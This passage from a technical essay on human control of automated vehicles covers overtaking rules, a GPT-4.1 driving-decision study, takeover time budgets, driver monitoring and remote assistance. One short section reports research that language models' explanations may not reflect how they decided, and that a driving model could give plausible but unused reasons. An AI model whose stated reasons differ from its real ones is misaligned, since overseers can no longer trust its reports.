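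An engineer could not build to these guidelines as they stand. The second seems to let the car cross the line because the passenger is late. The third allows this only if punctuality ranks above the law, and the guidelines don't settle whether it does. They also set no threshold for "fully maintained", and entering the opposite lane always carries some risk. The questionnaire asked the experts to rank the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker. Those answers would be more direct evidence about priorities, but the researchers left them for later work.

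According to one of the British experts, UK law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h). If so, the car in the example could legally pass its 13 km/h cyclist. Legislators can write such an exception and attach conditions to it. This seems better than letting each manufacturer decide when its cars may break the rule, because the line expresses the legislators' and road authority's reasons. Suryana and colleagues similarly recommend that policymakers consider giving automated vehicles some flexibility within regulated limits.

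### Where the car may be left to decide

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues object that the ordinary operational design domain focuses on technical conditions and on extending them. Their moral operational design domain also covers where the system *ought* to operate. They compare this to a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but ought to be used on nails.

The car should overtake the cyclist only if it can do so safely and the law permits it. On a straight, dry road, the car may be able to cross the line and pass safely, but if the law doesn't permit crossing, the manoeuvre is still outside the moral domain. On another road, the law may permit crossing, but heavy rain may prevent the car from seeing far enough ahead.

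The moral domain can also be narrower than the law. Suppose the cyclist is a small child who is wobbling. The car may be able to leave 1.5 metres, and the law may allow it to pass, but most people would probably want it to wait. The designers then have to express this in terms the car can detect, because a sentence about vulnerable children in the safety documents has no effect on a car that can't recognise them. If its software can't tell a child from an adult, the manufacturer could make it wait behind every cyclist near a school at certain hours, or exclude those streets from the domain.

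### A requirement and a test for the cyclist

The figures below are again invented to show the method. The car follows at 20 metres, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared to 40 km/h, and returns to its lane 10 metres ahead of the cyclist. Allowing 6.5 metres for the lengths of the car and the bicycle, it has to gain 36.5 metres on him. This takes 6.7 seconds, in which the car travels 61 metres and an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 94 metres. If the two cars are to be at least 3 seconds apart at the end, they need another 75 metres between them, since they approach each other at 25 metres per second. The total is

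61 + 94 + 75 = 230 metres.

A cautious engineer might require 250 metres. Even if the oncoming driver is speeding at 70 km/h, this leaves 1.9 seconds. The requirement could then read:

> On a two-way road with a solid centre line, an automated car behind a cyclist shall:
>
> 1. leave at least 1.5 metres between itself and the cyclist when it passes;
> 2. enter the opposite lane only if it can see that the next 250 metres of that lane are empty;
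> 3. cross the line only where the law permits this for passing a cyclist;
> 4. stay at least 20 metres behind the cyclist until it starts to pass;
> 5. start to pass within 5 seconds once rules 1 to 3 allow it.
>
> If two rules conflict, the lower-numbered rule prevails. Neither the passenger's hurry nor a vehicle behind shall change how the car applies rules 1 to 4.

Safety comes first in this order, followed by the law, the cyclist's comfort and everybody's travel time. Most of the experts who gave an opinion would probably rank the law lower. But an approval authority can hardly accept a car specified to break the law, and waiting delays the passenger by only minutes.

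The test starts from a scene in which the law permits overtaking, the opposite lane is clear and nobody is behind. The car must overtake in this scene. Without this requirement, a car that never overtakes would pass most of the remaining tests. The tester then changes the scene as follows.

| Change to the starting scene | Required behaviour |
|---|---|
| An oncoming car is 150 metres away | Wait |
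| The law does not permit crossing the line | Wait |
| The cyclist rides half a metre further from the edge | Pass half a metre further out |
| An oncoming car is 150 metres away and the passenger is late | Still wait |
| An oncoming car is 150 metres away and a driver behind sounds the horn | Still wait |
| The cyclist wears a different jacket | Pass as before |

Under the earlier takeover requirement, 59 successes in 59 runs counted as evidence of a 95 percent success rate. A 95 percent rate is much too low here, because it would allow the car to pull out in front of an oncoming vehicle once in 20 attempts. Demonstrating 99.9 percent in the same way takes 2,995 runs without a failure. A manufacturer would do most of these runs in simulation and repeat a smaller number on a test track.

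### Giving the reasons to a language model

Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, ran a test of this kind on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. They showed GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, mini and nano, a simulated view from the driver's seat. The prompt also gave facts such as the speeds and the distance to the cyclist. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. In their notation,

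D, E = f(S, I(R, T, L)),

where D is the decision, E the explanation, f the model and S the scene. I is the instruction, which contains the human reasons R, a method of reasoning T and a limit L on the length of the explanation. The researchers compared decisions made without R to decisions made with it. For R they used a policy built from the 13 categories in the interviews, which put avoiding physical harm first and told the model to weigh the other reasons against each other.

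No model overtook without the reasons. With them, the number of decisions to overtake in 30 runs on an empty road with a solid line was as follows:

| Reasoning method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Comparing the two options as separate branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The added text clearly changed the decisions, but the researchers always included all 13 reasons together, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. The policy also described legality as open to trade-offs, and that alone may have led the models to cross the line. In their discussion section, Suryana and colleagues disclaim any causal link between reasons and decisions, though their abstract refers to causal influence.

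A second experiment used GPT-4.1 with the branching method, which the researchers had chosen partly because it agreed with the experts. This time an oncoming car was in view, and the researchers varied five factors in 120 combinations, running each one 30 times. From a baseline overtaking rate of 12.4 percent, their statistical model predicts the following rates when one factor changes.

| Change | Odds of overtaking multiplied by | Predicted rate |
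|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds from collision instead of 1.7 | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| A vehicle is behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist instead of 12 | 0.95 (not significant) | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

GPT-4.1 responded in the right direction to the oncoming car, which is the most important result for safety. But the length of the explanation had the largest effect, even though it is no reason to overtake or to wait. With the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the same statistical model predicts overtaking in 74 percent of runs with explanations of unlimited length and 4 percent with short ones. The image classifier that detected snow instead of wolves failed in the same way.

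The effect of the vehicle behind is also puzzling, because it made overtaking more likely when there was an oncoming car, but in an earlier comparison on an otherwise empty road it reduced GPT-4.1's overtaking rate from 77 to 40 percent. Small differences between conditions are not very reliable in any case, because the results vary even for what appears to be the same empty-road scene. One table shows 30 overtaking decisions out of 30, and another shows rates equivalent to 23 or 29 out of 30, depending on the length of the explanation.

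In the earlier comparison, GPT-4.1 overtook in 93 percent of runs when the oncoming car was 8.5 seconds away and the model's explanation could be any length. The paper counts this as agreement with the experts, but the experts had judged a scene with an empty lane. These answers also took 19.6 seconds on average, more than twice the time to collision. Short answers took 5.6 seconds, and the model never overtook when it gave them.

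Suryana and colleagues then connected GPT-4.1 to a driving simulator, using short explanations. The model overtook when the road was clear and waited when a car was coming. The simulated car kept to the cyclist's speed until each answer arrived. The test shows that software can turn the model's answers into manoeuvres, but it shows much less about a car on a real road, because the prompt supplied the speeds, distances and presence of a vehicle behind, all of which a real car has to detect for itself. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a newer one may respond differently, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

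### Who ranks the reasons

Setting an order of priority involves a moral choice, and a critic might say that the order merely disguises that choice as engineering. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that designers cannot avoid such choices and that people will disagree about them. A car without a written order still passes cyclists at some distance, so somebody has already made the choice, perhaps without noticing. Writing the order down at least lets cyclists and authorities see the choice and object to it.

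Who writes the priority order still matters, because manufacturers sell cars to passengers, not to cyclists. Legislators and approval authorities should therefore set the safety limits and the exceptions to the law. Within those bounds, manufacturers can decide how to trade comfort against travel time. Whoever approves the order also has to meet the tracing condition. An expert in the interviews pointed out that customs about who gives way differ between places, so one order may not suit every country.

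Asking *whose* reasons the car should follow also raises a philosophical difficulty. On many moral theories, the fact that a cyclist could get hurt is a reason for everybody, so it isn't any one person's reason. An engineer can largely avoid this problem by specifying the fact the car must respond to, such as a cyclist being less than 1.5 metres away. The specification must then separately name who is accountable for the response.

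### Learned driving policies without identifiable reasons

Some automated cars use a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. The network may have no part that corresponds to "the cyclist needs room", in which case engineers can't inspect that reason or rank it against others. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't solve this. The CARE-Drive paper cites research in which language models' explanations did not reliably reflect how they had reached their answers. It also points out that some driving models learn from explanations that people wrote after watching videos of driving. Such a model could learn to give plausible reasons that play no part in its decisions.

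One reply is that tracking concerns behaviour, and a tester can change the scene around a car without knowing what happens inside the network. This is a good reply, but the results cover only the scenes tested. A network could also pass for the wrong reason, as with the crossing guard's vest, so the tester also has to vary details that should make no difference.

Engineers can also keep the reasons outside the network. Suryana's dissertation describes a supervisory layer that works alongside the existing planning and control software, so engineers don't have to design a new controller. The layer contains the human reasons in machine-readable form, evaluates possible paths against them and adjusts the car's behaviour. Engineers can read and correct it even if they can't interpret the rest of the system.

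The method suits systems built from separate modules, because the supervisor needs access to the car's candidate paths. If a single network outputs only one path, the supervisor could still block a pass that left the cyclist 0.4 metres, but it would have no better path to select. The method also depends on what the car detects. Suryana proposes that tracking has to operate in every component, from perception and prediction to evaluation and control. If the perception software misses the cyclist, the supervisor will approve a path that would hit him.

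## Checking that the person in charge can act in time

If the perception software misses a cyclist, a person may still be able to prevent the collision if there is enough time. To check this, a design team can compare how much time is left before the collision becomes unavoidable with how long the person needs to notice the danger, understand it, decide what to do and do it. If the person needs more time than is left, they do not have control, even if they are attentive and have a duty to intervene.

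### How much time the situation leaves

Suppose someone could first detect the danger at a distance D, the machine is travelling at speed v, and it needs a distance S to stop. The person then has

t = (D − S) / v

before the machine must start to brake.

Cars, trains and ships need very different distances to stop. The British Highway Code gives a braking distance of 75 metres from 70 mph (113 km/h), and a car braking equally hard from 130 km/h needs about 100 metres. A passenger train slowing at a plausible 0.9 metres per second squared needs about 1.1 km from 160 km/h. Under the International Maritime Organization's manoeuvring standards, most large ships should be able to stop within 15 ship lengths with the engines full astern, which is 3 km for a 200-metre ship.

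| Machine | Time the person takes | Distance covered meanwhile | Distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 130 km/h | 10 seconds | 360 m | 100 m | 460 m |
| Train at 160 km/h | 10 seconds | 440 m | 1.1 km | 1.5 km |
| Ship at 18 knots | 2 minutes | 1.1 km | 3 km | 4.1 km |
| Ship at 18 knots | 10 minutes | 5.6 km | 3 km | 8.6 km |

The person's response takes up nearly four-fifths of the car's total stopping distance but less than a third of the train's, so a faster response shortens the car's distance much more in proportion. Even if the train driver reacted instantly, the train would need 1.1 km to stop, which is why drivers brake in response to signals long before they can see what is in the way.

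A ship can also turn away, and under the same standards it should travel no more than 4.5 ship lengths forward as it does so, which is 900 metres here. An officer who takes ten minutes to act therefore needs 6.5 km rather than 8.6 km. But if another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, the gap closes twice as fast, by 11 km in ten minutes.

### What takeover experiments measure

Most of the evidence on how long people need to take over comes from studies of car drivers. In a typical experiment, drivers in a simulator do something other than driving, then respond to a takeover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on the subject, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input as conscious when the driver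 turns the steering wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way.

The largest analysis of experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average was 1.14 seconds in manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers in real cars. Liang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that real cars and simulators can produce different results. A simpler explanation is that manufacturers use trained test drivers, who are already watching the road. If so, the 1.14-second average is little use for predicting how quickly someone watching a film will take over.

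An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning a few people take much longer than the rest. In a 2018 experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, about four in ten would take longer than the average, one in 20 more than 7.8 seconds, and one in 100 more than 10.3 seconds. These are only estimates, and some drivers may have taken their time because the situation wasn't urgent.

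Drivers seem to adjust their pace to the time they have. In a 2013 experiment at 120 km/h, they took over in 2.10 seconds on average when they had five seconds and in 2.89 when they had seven. A short takeover time may therefore mean that drivers felt rushed rather than that they were ready.

### How long the budget should be

Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer. The buffer gives the driver time to steady the car and carry out the manoeuvre, and allows for error in the predicted takeover time. From ten studies that recommended a budget, they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, so most of the budget comes after the driver's first input.

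The six-second average is less reliable than it appears because it partly reflects which time budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. A team that tested four and seven seconds recommended seven, and a team that tested up to 15 recommended 15.

A budget can also be too long. Drivers may think a very early request is a false alarm and ignore it, which is dangerous if they never return to it. In a study that tried budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, the researchers considered ten seconds acceptable. But older people in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Because no single number suits everybody, Liang and colleagues want the car to predict how long its driver will take and set the budget accordingly.

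This is sensible in principle, but the prediction doesn't give the driver more time. If the car can't detect a closed lane until it is 400 metres away, and its camera shows that the driver is half asleep, it can give him longer only by slowing down. It would also have to make correct predictions for the slowest drivers, and experiments collect the fewest examples of them.

### Holding the wheel without knowing what is happening

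A driver may have her hands on the wheel after two seconds but not yet have seen the motorcycle beside her. The psychologist Mica Endsley's model divides situation awareness into three stages. The driver has to perceive the motorcycle, understand that it blocks the next lane, and foresee where it will be when she wants to move over. Takeover time, as most experiments measure it, can end before she has completed any of these stages.

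Early studies recommended giving drivers three to five seconds to take over. According to *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021), these figures were based on the average times of expert drivers who were only waiting to take over. The paper also cites eye-movement evidence that drivers need more time after taking control to perceive everything relevant. *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that drivers need seven to ten seconds or more to become accurately aware of the situation and take over safely. Even seven seconds may be too short, since drivers given that long in the 2013 experiment still had low situation awareness.

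*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator study in which 57 drivers each took over nine times. The car was on a two-lane motorway with a speed limit of 100 km/h, and the request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task the drivers were doing. They measured situation awareness and "spare capacity", which is what the driver feels able to do minus what the situation demands.

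Drivers with better situation awareness responded sooner, but spare capacity mattered more for how well they took over. A driver can therefore respond quickly and still drive badly because the traffic is too much for them. A manufacturer that tested only response times might improve the alert without addressing the harder problem of drivers being overloaded.

Each of these drivers had been in automated mode for only 30 to 60 seconds when the request came, and knew that one was coming. The results probably overstate how well drivers would respond after an uneventful hour on the motorway. A better test would include that hour, then check whether drivers are aware of the traffic when they take over, by blanking the simulator's screens at their first input and asking where the nearby vehicles are.

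### Two to ten minutes in a control room

Johnsen and Park suggest that an operator typically needs between two and ten minutes to handle an unexpected situation. They base this range on the EEMUA 191 alarm limit and the example of the pilots of flight 1549. They add that nobody should blame operators who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation.

If road authorities applied that to driving, they could hardly ever blame a driver, since most emergencies on the road are over within seconds. Drivers manage with so little time because they can see the road directly, most hazards are familiar, and they have few options beyond braking and steering. A control-room operator, by contrast, may have to work out from a dozen readings what is happening inside a pipe.

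The figures apply better to a driver whose situation resembles the operator's. If the car hands over control with three warning lights on and the steering feels wrong, the driver has to diagnose a fault in a system she can't see. The time allowed will then probably be too short if it was based on closed lanes. It may also be too short for a remote assistant who joins by video link and doesn't know how the car got there.

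The range is more plausible at sea. Johnsen and Park report that the radar aids officers use to avoid collisions take one to three minutes to identify a problem, so an officer with two minutes to respond could run out of time before the aid had finished. However, more time doesn't help if the bridge displays the wrong things. They cite an analysis of 23 accidents involving supply ships, in which a failure to perceive what was going on contributed to 13, probably because of poor displays and insufficient training.

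### Why supervision wears down

In the cases so far, the person has had an alert to respond to. A driver supervising a level 2 car may get no alert, because the car hasn't detected its own mistake. She has to notice the danger herself, so she has to keep watching the road and the car even though the car nearly always drives correctly.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with the rare, difficult ones. The operator then gets less practice but needs more skill. Johnsen and Park conclude that operators need more training as automation increases. They also cite a related paradox from a 2021 paper by Peter Hancock: supervision is monotonous and makes people less vigilant, but a crisis requires a quick, skilled response.

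A driver may fail to intervene in time, or intervene badly, for several reasons. If she has seen the car brake correctly many times, she may trust it in a situation it can't handle. She may lose track of which functions are on, and wait for the car to slow down when only lane-keeping is active. Or she may notice the danger but steer clumsily because she hasn't driven in heavy rain for a year. Driving tests mostly examine vehicle handling. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* describes a mismatch between the handling skills drivers have and the supervisory skills automated driving requires.

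Experiments can leave these failures out of their results. Liang, Kästle and colleagues excluded 16 of their 513 takeovers because the participant had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that switched modes. That was reasonable for their analysis, but a driver forgetting the car's mode is one of the most important cases on a real road, and an approval test should count it as a failure.

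*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a broad review, calls it unrealistic to expect a level 3 driver to stay alert and quickly regain situation awareness. The objection about staying alert applies more strongly to level 2, which, unlike level 3, requires the driver to watch the road throughout.

### What Tesla drivers said

Interviews with users of such a system show how overtrust can develop. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, recruited users of Tesla's Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" Beta, both level 2 systems, through online forums and social media, mostly in North America. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, later analysed 99 interviews with users of the Beta version. They searched the transcripts for words such as "brake" near words such as "safe"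 or "trust". They then classified whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want, which they treated as a sign of tracking.

| What the driver expressed | Car followed the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

The counts are totals of the paper's results for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. Drivers never said they felt unsafe when the car was doing what they wanted. When it wasn't, they talked about safety in 50 instances and still felt safe in 13 of them.

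One driver explained that he felt very safe because he kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, so that he could override sudden braking. Another braked manually when the car approached stop signs too fast, but had never felt unsafe. Others assumed that the car's decisions were better than their own, for instance when it changed into a lane that turned out to be faster. The first two drivers felt safe because they were confident that they could take over in time, but nobody had measured whether they could.

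The numbers are counts of remarks, not drivers, and the search would have missed anyone who used different words. People who join Tesla forums and volunteer for an interview are probably keener on the technology than most owners. Suryana and colleagues also had no recordings from the cars, so a driver who described an easy takeover may have nearly crashed. The study is still good evidence that a manufacturer can't use drivers' sense of safety as proof that the drivers are in control.

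### Whether driver monitoring works

Manufacturers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring their eyes and hands, as the rules for driver assistance require, but eye and hand positions are only indirect signs of attention.

In their review, Liang and colleagues compare the signals a car might use to predict how quickly its driver will respond. Their table rates sensors on the steering wheel and pedals as widely validated, but cameras that track visual attention only as "emerging", because they can fail in poor light or when their view is blocked. The accompanying text describes both as consistently validated and ready for use, but the table's lower rating for cameras is safer to rely on. Heart-rate monitors and similar devices, which might reveal the driver's mental state, are also only emerging, and movement makes their readings noisy.

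Evidence from cars on sale is discouraging, though some of it is a few years old. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems and judged 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. The ratings assess design rather than drivers' behaviour. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their warnings. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating whether the remedy was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

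Monitoring may still help. A warning probably makes many drivers look up, and a driver watching the road is more likely to see a stopped truck than one looking at a phone. But a manufacturer that wants to rely on monitoring should have to show that monitored drivers respond in time to an unexpected failure, not just how often they look up after a warning.

### Sharing the steering or trading it

Another way to keep drivers involved is to have them steer together with the automation. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared two ways of doing this in a simulator. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both turn the wheel, and the driver can feel the automation's steering through it. In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stops steering when the driver pushes the wheel with more than a small force, and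 gradually takes over again starting one second after the driver stops pushing.

The researchers recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36 from Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove along a rural road at 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles while others approached in the opposite lane. They could steer but not brake or accelerate. After a manual drive, each participant did four drives with shared control and four with traded control, in random order. In every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver had done nothing.

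The researchers recorded reaction time, steering force, the closest approach to a collision and several other measures. After each drive, the participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed with seven statements, including that they had sufficient control and that they felt responsible.

With shared control, drivers reacted faster, intervened more often, used less force and kept a greater margin from the motorcyclist. They also rated it higher for control, understanding the car and working with it, although the researchers treat the comparisons of ratings as exploratory.

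Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers measured it, though. With shared control, they counted a reaction as soon as the driver's force opposed the automation's, but with traded control they counted it when the driver had taken over the steering. They also counted interventions differently. The greater margin from the motorcyclist doesn't have this problem, but it is the weakest of the four effects.

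Drivers' ratings of how they felt often didn't match their behaviour. The researchers had predicted 15 links between the two and confirmed only one. The more a driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them, although the car was following a fixed path and didn't understand any driver. Drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control, a statistically significant link but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

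The researchers considered whether feeling in control made drivers complacent. That doesn't fit the comparison between the two arrangements, since shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger feeling of control. They also suggested that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which feels more like being in control. The link between late reactions and feeling in control may also be due to chance. If no real links existed, 15 tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce about 0.75 false positives on average. A strict correction for 15 tests would keep the link between fighting and feeling understood (p = 0.001), but not this one (p = 0.014).

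The participants were young, knew that the automation might fail, and met a failure in every automated drive. The researchers therefore present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings. Participants felt responsible in both arrangements. Telling them beforehand that they had to intervene seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, even though they couldn't brake. So a driver may sincerely accept responsibility for something they can't prevent, and this would count as a success on a questionnaire.

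Suryana concludes in his dissertation that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. One of his propositions is that drivers will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Some simulator participants did say that distrusting the car made them feel more responsible. But few people would buy a car that kept them worried, and those who did might be worn out by the time they had to act. If the proposition is right, it is an argument against relying on supervision for long journeys.

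### Checking a design step by step

*Safety-critical task analysis* is the most direct way to find out what the person has to do. The team lists each task whose failure could cause serious harm, breaks it into steps, and records what information each step requires, how long it takes and what could go wrong. In the invented example below, a level 3 car encounters a closed lane while its driver is reading.

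| Step | What the driver needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | A sound and a vibration | 1 second |
| Put down the book and look up | Free hands and a clear view | 1.5 seconds |
| Understand the situation | A display showing which lane is closed; mirrors | 4 seconds |
| Decide to change lanes | A gap in the traffic | 1 second |
| Change lanes | Steering that responds normally | 4 seconds |
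| Total | | 11.5 seconds |

Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), can detect the closure 500 metres ahead, and would need 163 metres to brake to a stop at a moderate 4 metres per second squared. The time available is (500 − 163) / 36.1 = 9.3 seconds, which is 2.2 seconds too short, so the design fails. A clearer display might shorten the four seconds listed in the table for understanding, whereas a louder alarm could save at most part of the first second.

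The times should come from slow drivers rather than average ones. Adding up the slowest times for each step can overestimate the total, because few people are slow at every step, although a tired driver may be. The team therefore also has to time real users through the whole sequence.

Those tests need to include rare events, and each participant can be surprised only once. The 57 drivers in the memory-task experiment made 513 takeovers, of which at most 57 were surprises. A manufacturer that has to show 59 successes out of 59 should therefore count only each driver's first emergency, ideally after a long, boring drive.

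Workload can be too high or too low, and both need checking. Johnsen and Park mention NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort. It can show that a driver was overwhelmed in heavy traffic. Johnsen and Park also want designers to assess boredom and whether people can handle a surprise when little is happening.

A control room can log its high-priority alarms and compare the count with the limit of six an hour, but that limit has no particular meaning in a car. The team can still list every alert the car might give within the same ten seconds and decide which ones to hold back, such as a low washer fluid warning just after a takeover request.

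CRIOP, the Norwegian method for checking control rooms, brings many of these checks together. To update it, Johnsen, Aminoff and colleagues re-examined ten accident investigations, interviewed 14 experts and held workshops with companies, then added about 20 questions and removed about ten (*Bakgrunn og resultater fra MAS prosjektet*, 2025, a SINTEF report in Norwegian). The checklists follow the stages of a project. At the start, the team defines the problem and decides what people and machines will do. During detailed design it checks displays, alarms and workload, and in operation it monitors the alarms and looks for conditions that make mistakes more likely.

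Some of the new questions would suit a vehicle specification with little change. They cover whether the AI system's logic is transparent enough, whether the operator can easily take over, and whether anyone documents the number of alarms over time. In the other half of the method, operators and specialists go through accident scenarios together, ask what could go wrong at each point, and describe near misses from their own work. A fleet operator could do the same for a scenario in which a shuttle stalls on a level crossing.

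A checklist's usefulness depends on the people who fill it in. Johnsen and colleagues cite a review of about ten Norwegian offshore projects, which found that the projects handled physical matters such as workplace layout well but dealt poorly with how people think and how work is organised. Someone in a hurry can also easily answer yes to "can the operator easily take over?" It helps to add a number, by asking whether the operator can take over within nine seconds and how the team knows.

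### When the person needs too long

Johnsen and Park recommend the *hierarchy of controls*, a standard ranking of safety measures. Removing a hazard comes first, then substituting something safer, then engineering measures such as alarms, then procedures and training, and then protective equipment. This order is also a good guide when a time budget fails.

The manufacturer can make up the car's 2.2-second shortfall by giving the driver more warning. A driver who needs 11.5 seconds covers 415 metres in that time, so the car needs information about the closure at least 415 + 163 = 578 metres ahead. Better sensors might provide it, or the road authority could transmit the position of roadworks. The second solution adds the authority to the list of people who control the car, and the car needs another plan for unreported closures.

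Alternatively, the manufacturer can narrow the operational design domain by limiting the car to 110 km/h. At that speed, the car needs 117 metres to stop, which leaves its driver (500 − 117) / 30.6 = 12.5 seconds, a second more than needed. Customers may dislike the lower limit, but it requires no new hardware and works for every closure the car can detect at 500 metres.

If neither solution is practical, the design must not rely on the person. The car then has to change lanes or stop by itself, and the driver may help but is no longer the safeguard. For a level 2 system whose failures come without warning, there may be no alert to give earlier, so the choice is often between narrowing the domain and building a car that can detect its own mistakes.

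Training and reminders belong lower in the hierarchy. When a driver has enough time, they can help the driver use it well, but they cannot make up a shortfall of two seconds.

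## Setting up remote assistance and remote driving

When a driverless taxi can't find a way past a fire engine, the company can have a remote person either advise the car or drive it. These two arrangements place very different demands on the connection and on the remote person, though a passenger may not notice the difference.

### Advising the car or driving it

A remote driver steers by video, and the car keeps moving while the images reach the driver, the driver reacts and the command travels back. In 0.3 seconds, a car covers 1.3 metres at 10 mph (16 km/h), 4.2 metres at 50 km/h and 10.8 metres at 130 km/h. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on an investigation into American driverless vehicle companies, cites 2019 research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. A remote driver therefore needs a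 short, steady delay and a wide live view, and can drive only one vehicle at a time.

In remote assistance, a half-second delay rarely matters, because the car checks its surroundings again before it acts on the assistant's answer or suggested path. One assistant can also help many cars in turn. But the assistant may have only seconds to understand an unfamiliar scene.

Bad advice from a remote assistant can cause a dangerous manoeuvre, even though companies stress that assistants only give advice. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. In January 2024, another Waymo went through a red light in San Francisco after an assistant's mistake, and a moped rider who had started to cross the junction fell.

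All seven companies in the investigation claimed that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The claim is believable when the advice conflicts with something the vehicle can detect. If a remote assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can wait. But if a car requests help because it can't determine whether a worker's wave means stop or go, it has no independent way to check the answer.

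Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, has argued that a remote job is safety-critical if a mistake in it can contribute to a crash, whatever the company calls the job. That seems right, and a specification should identify the questions where a remote worker's wrong answer could hurt somebody.

### What seven companies told a senator

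In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies, and his office later published all seven replies. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which makes driverless trucks. The table shows one-way transmission delays, some of which come from the companies' later correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Stated delay, one way | Where they work |
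|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths, tell the car to move or stop | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms to the car | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California |
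| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | Worst case 333 ms | United States |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats Waymo's longer delay from abroad as a safety risk. An extra tenth of a second is a minor problem when the assistant is giving advice, because the assistant also needs time to look at the scene and respond. Waymo wrote in its letter that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". The senator had asked how long a vehicle waits for a human, but no company gave a number in the published letters. The companies probably have one, since Motional evaluates its assistants partly on how quickly they connect and resolve requests, and Waymo measures handling time.

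About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They must have a Philippine driving licence and good English, and Waymo trains them on the road rules where its cars operate. Only its American staff handle collisions and other complex emergencies. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence doesn't show that an assistant knows American road rules. It asks, without answering, whether the assistant in the school bus case had an American licence. A test on school buses, road signs and police hand signals would be better evidence of that knowledge than either licence. Waymo already certifies assistants separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months, so it could add such a test fairly easily.

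Working hours differ a lot too. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts. Those at May Mobility work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company gives evidence that its schedule keeps people alert.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla is the only one of the seven whose remote staff drive cars in ordinary service. According to Tesla's letter, they do so only after other kinds of help have failed. They can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services.

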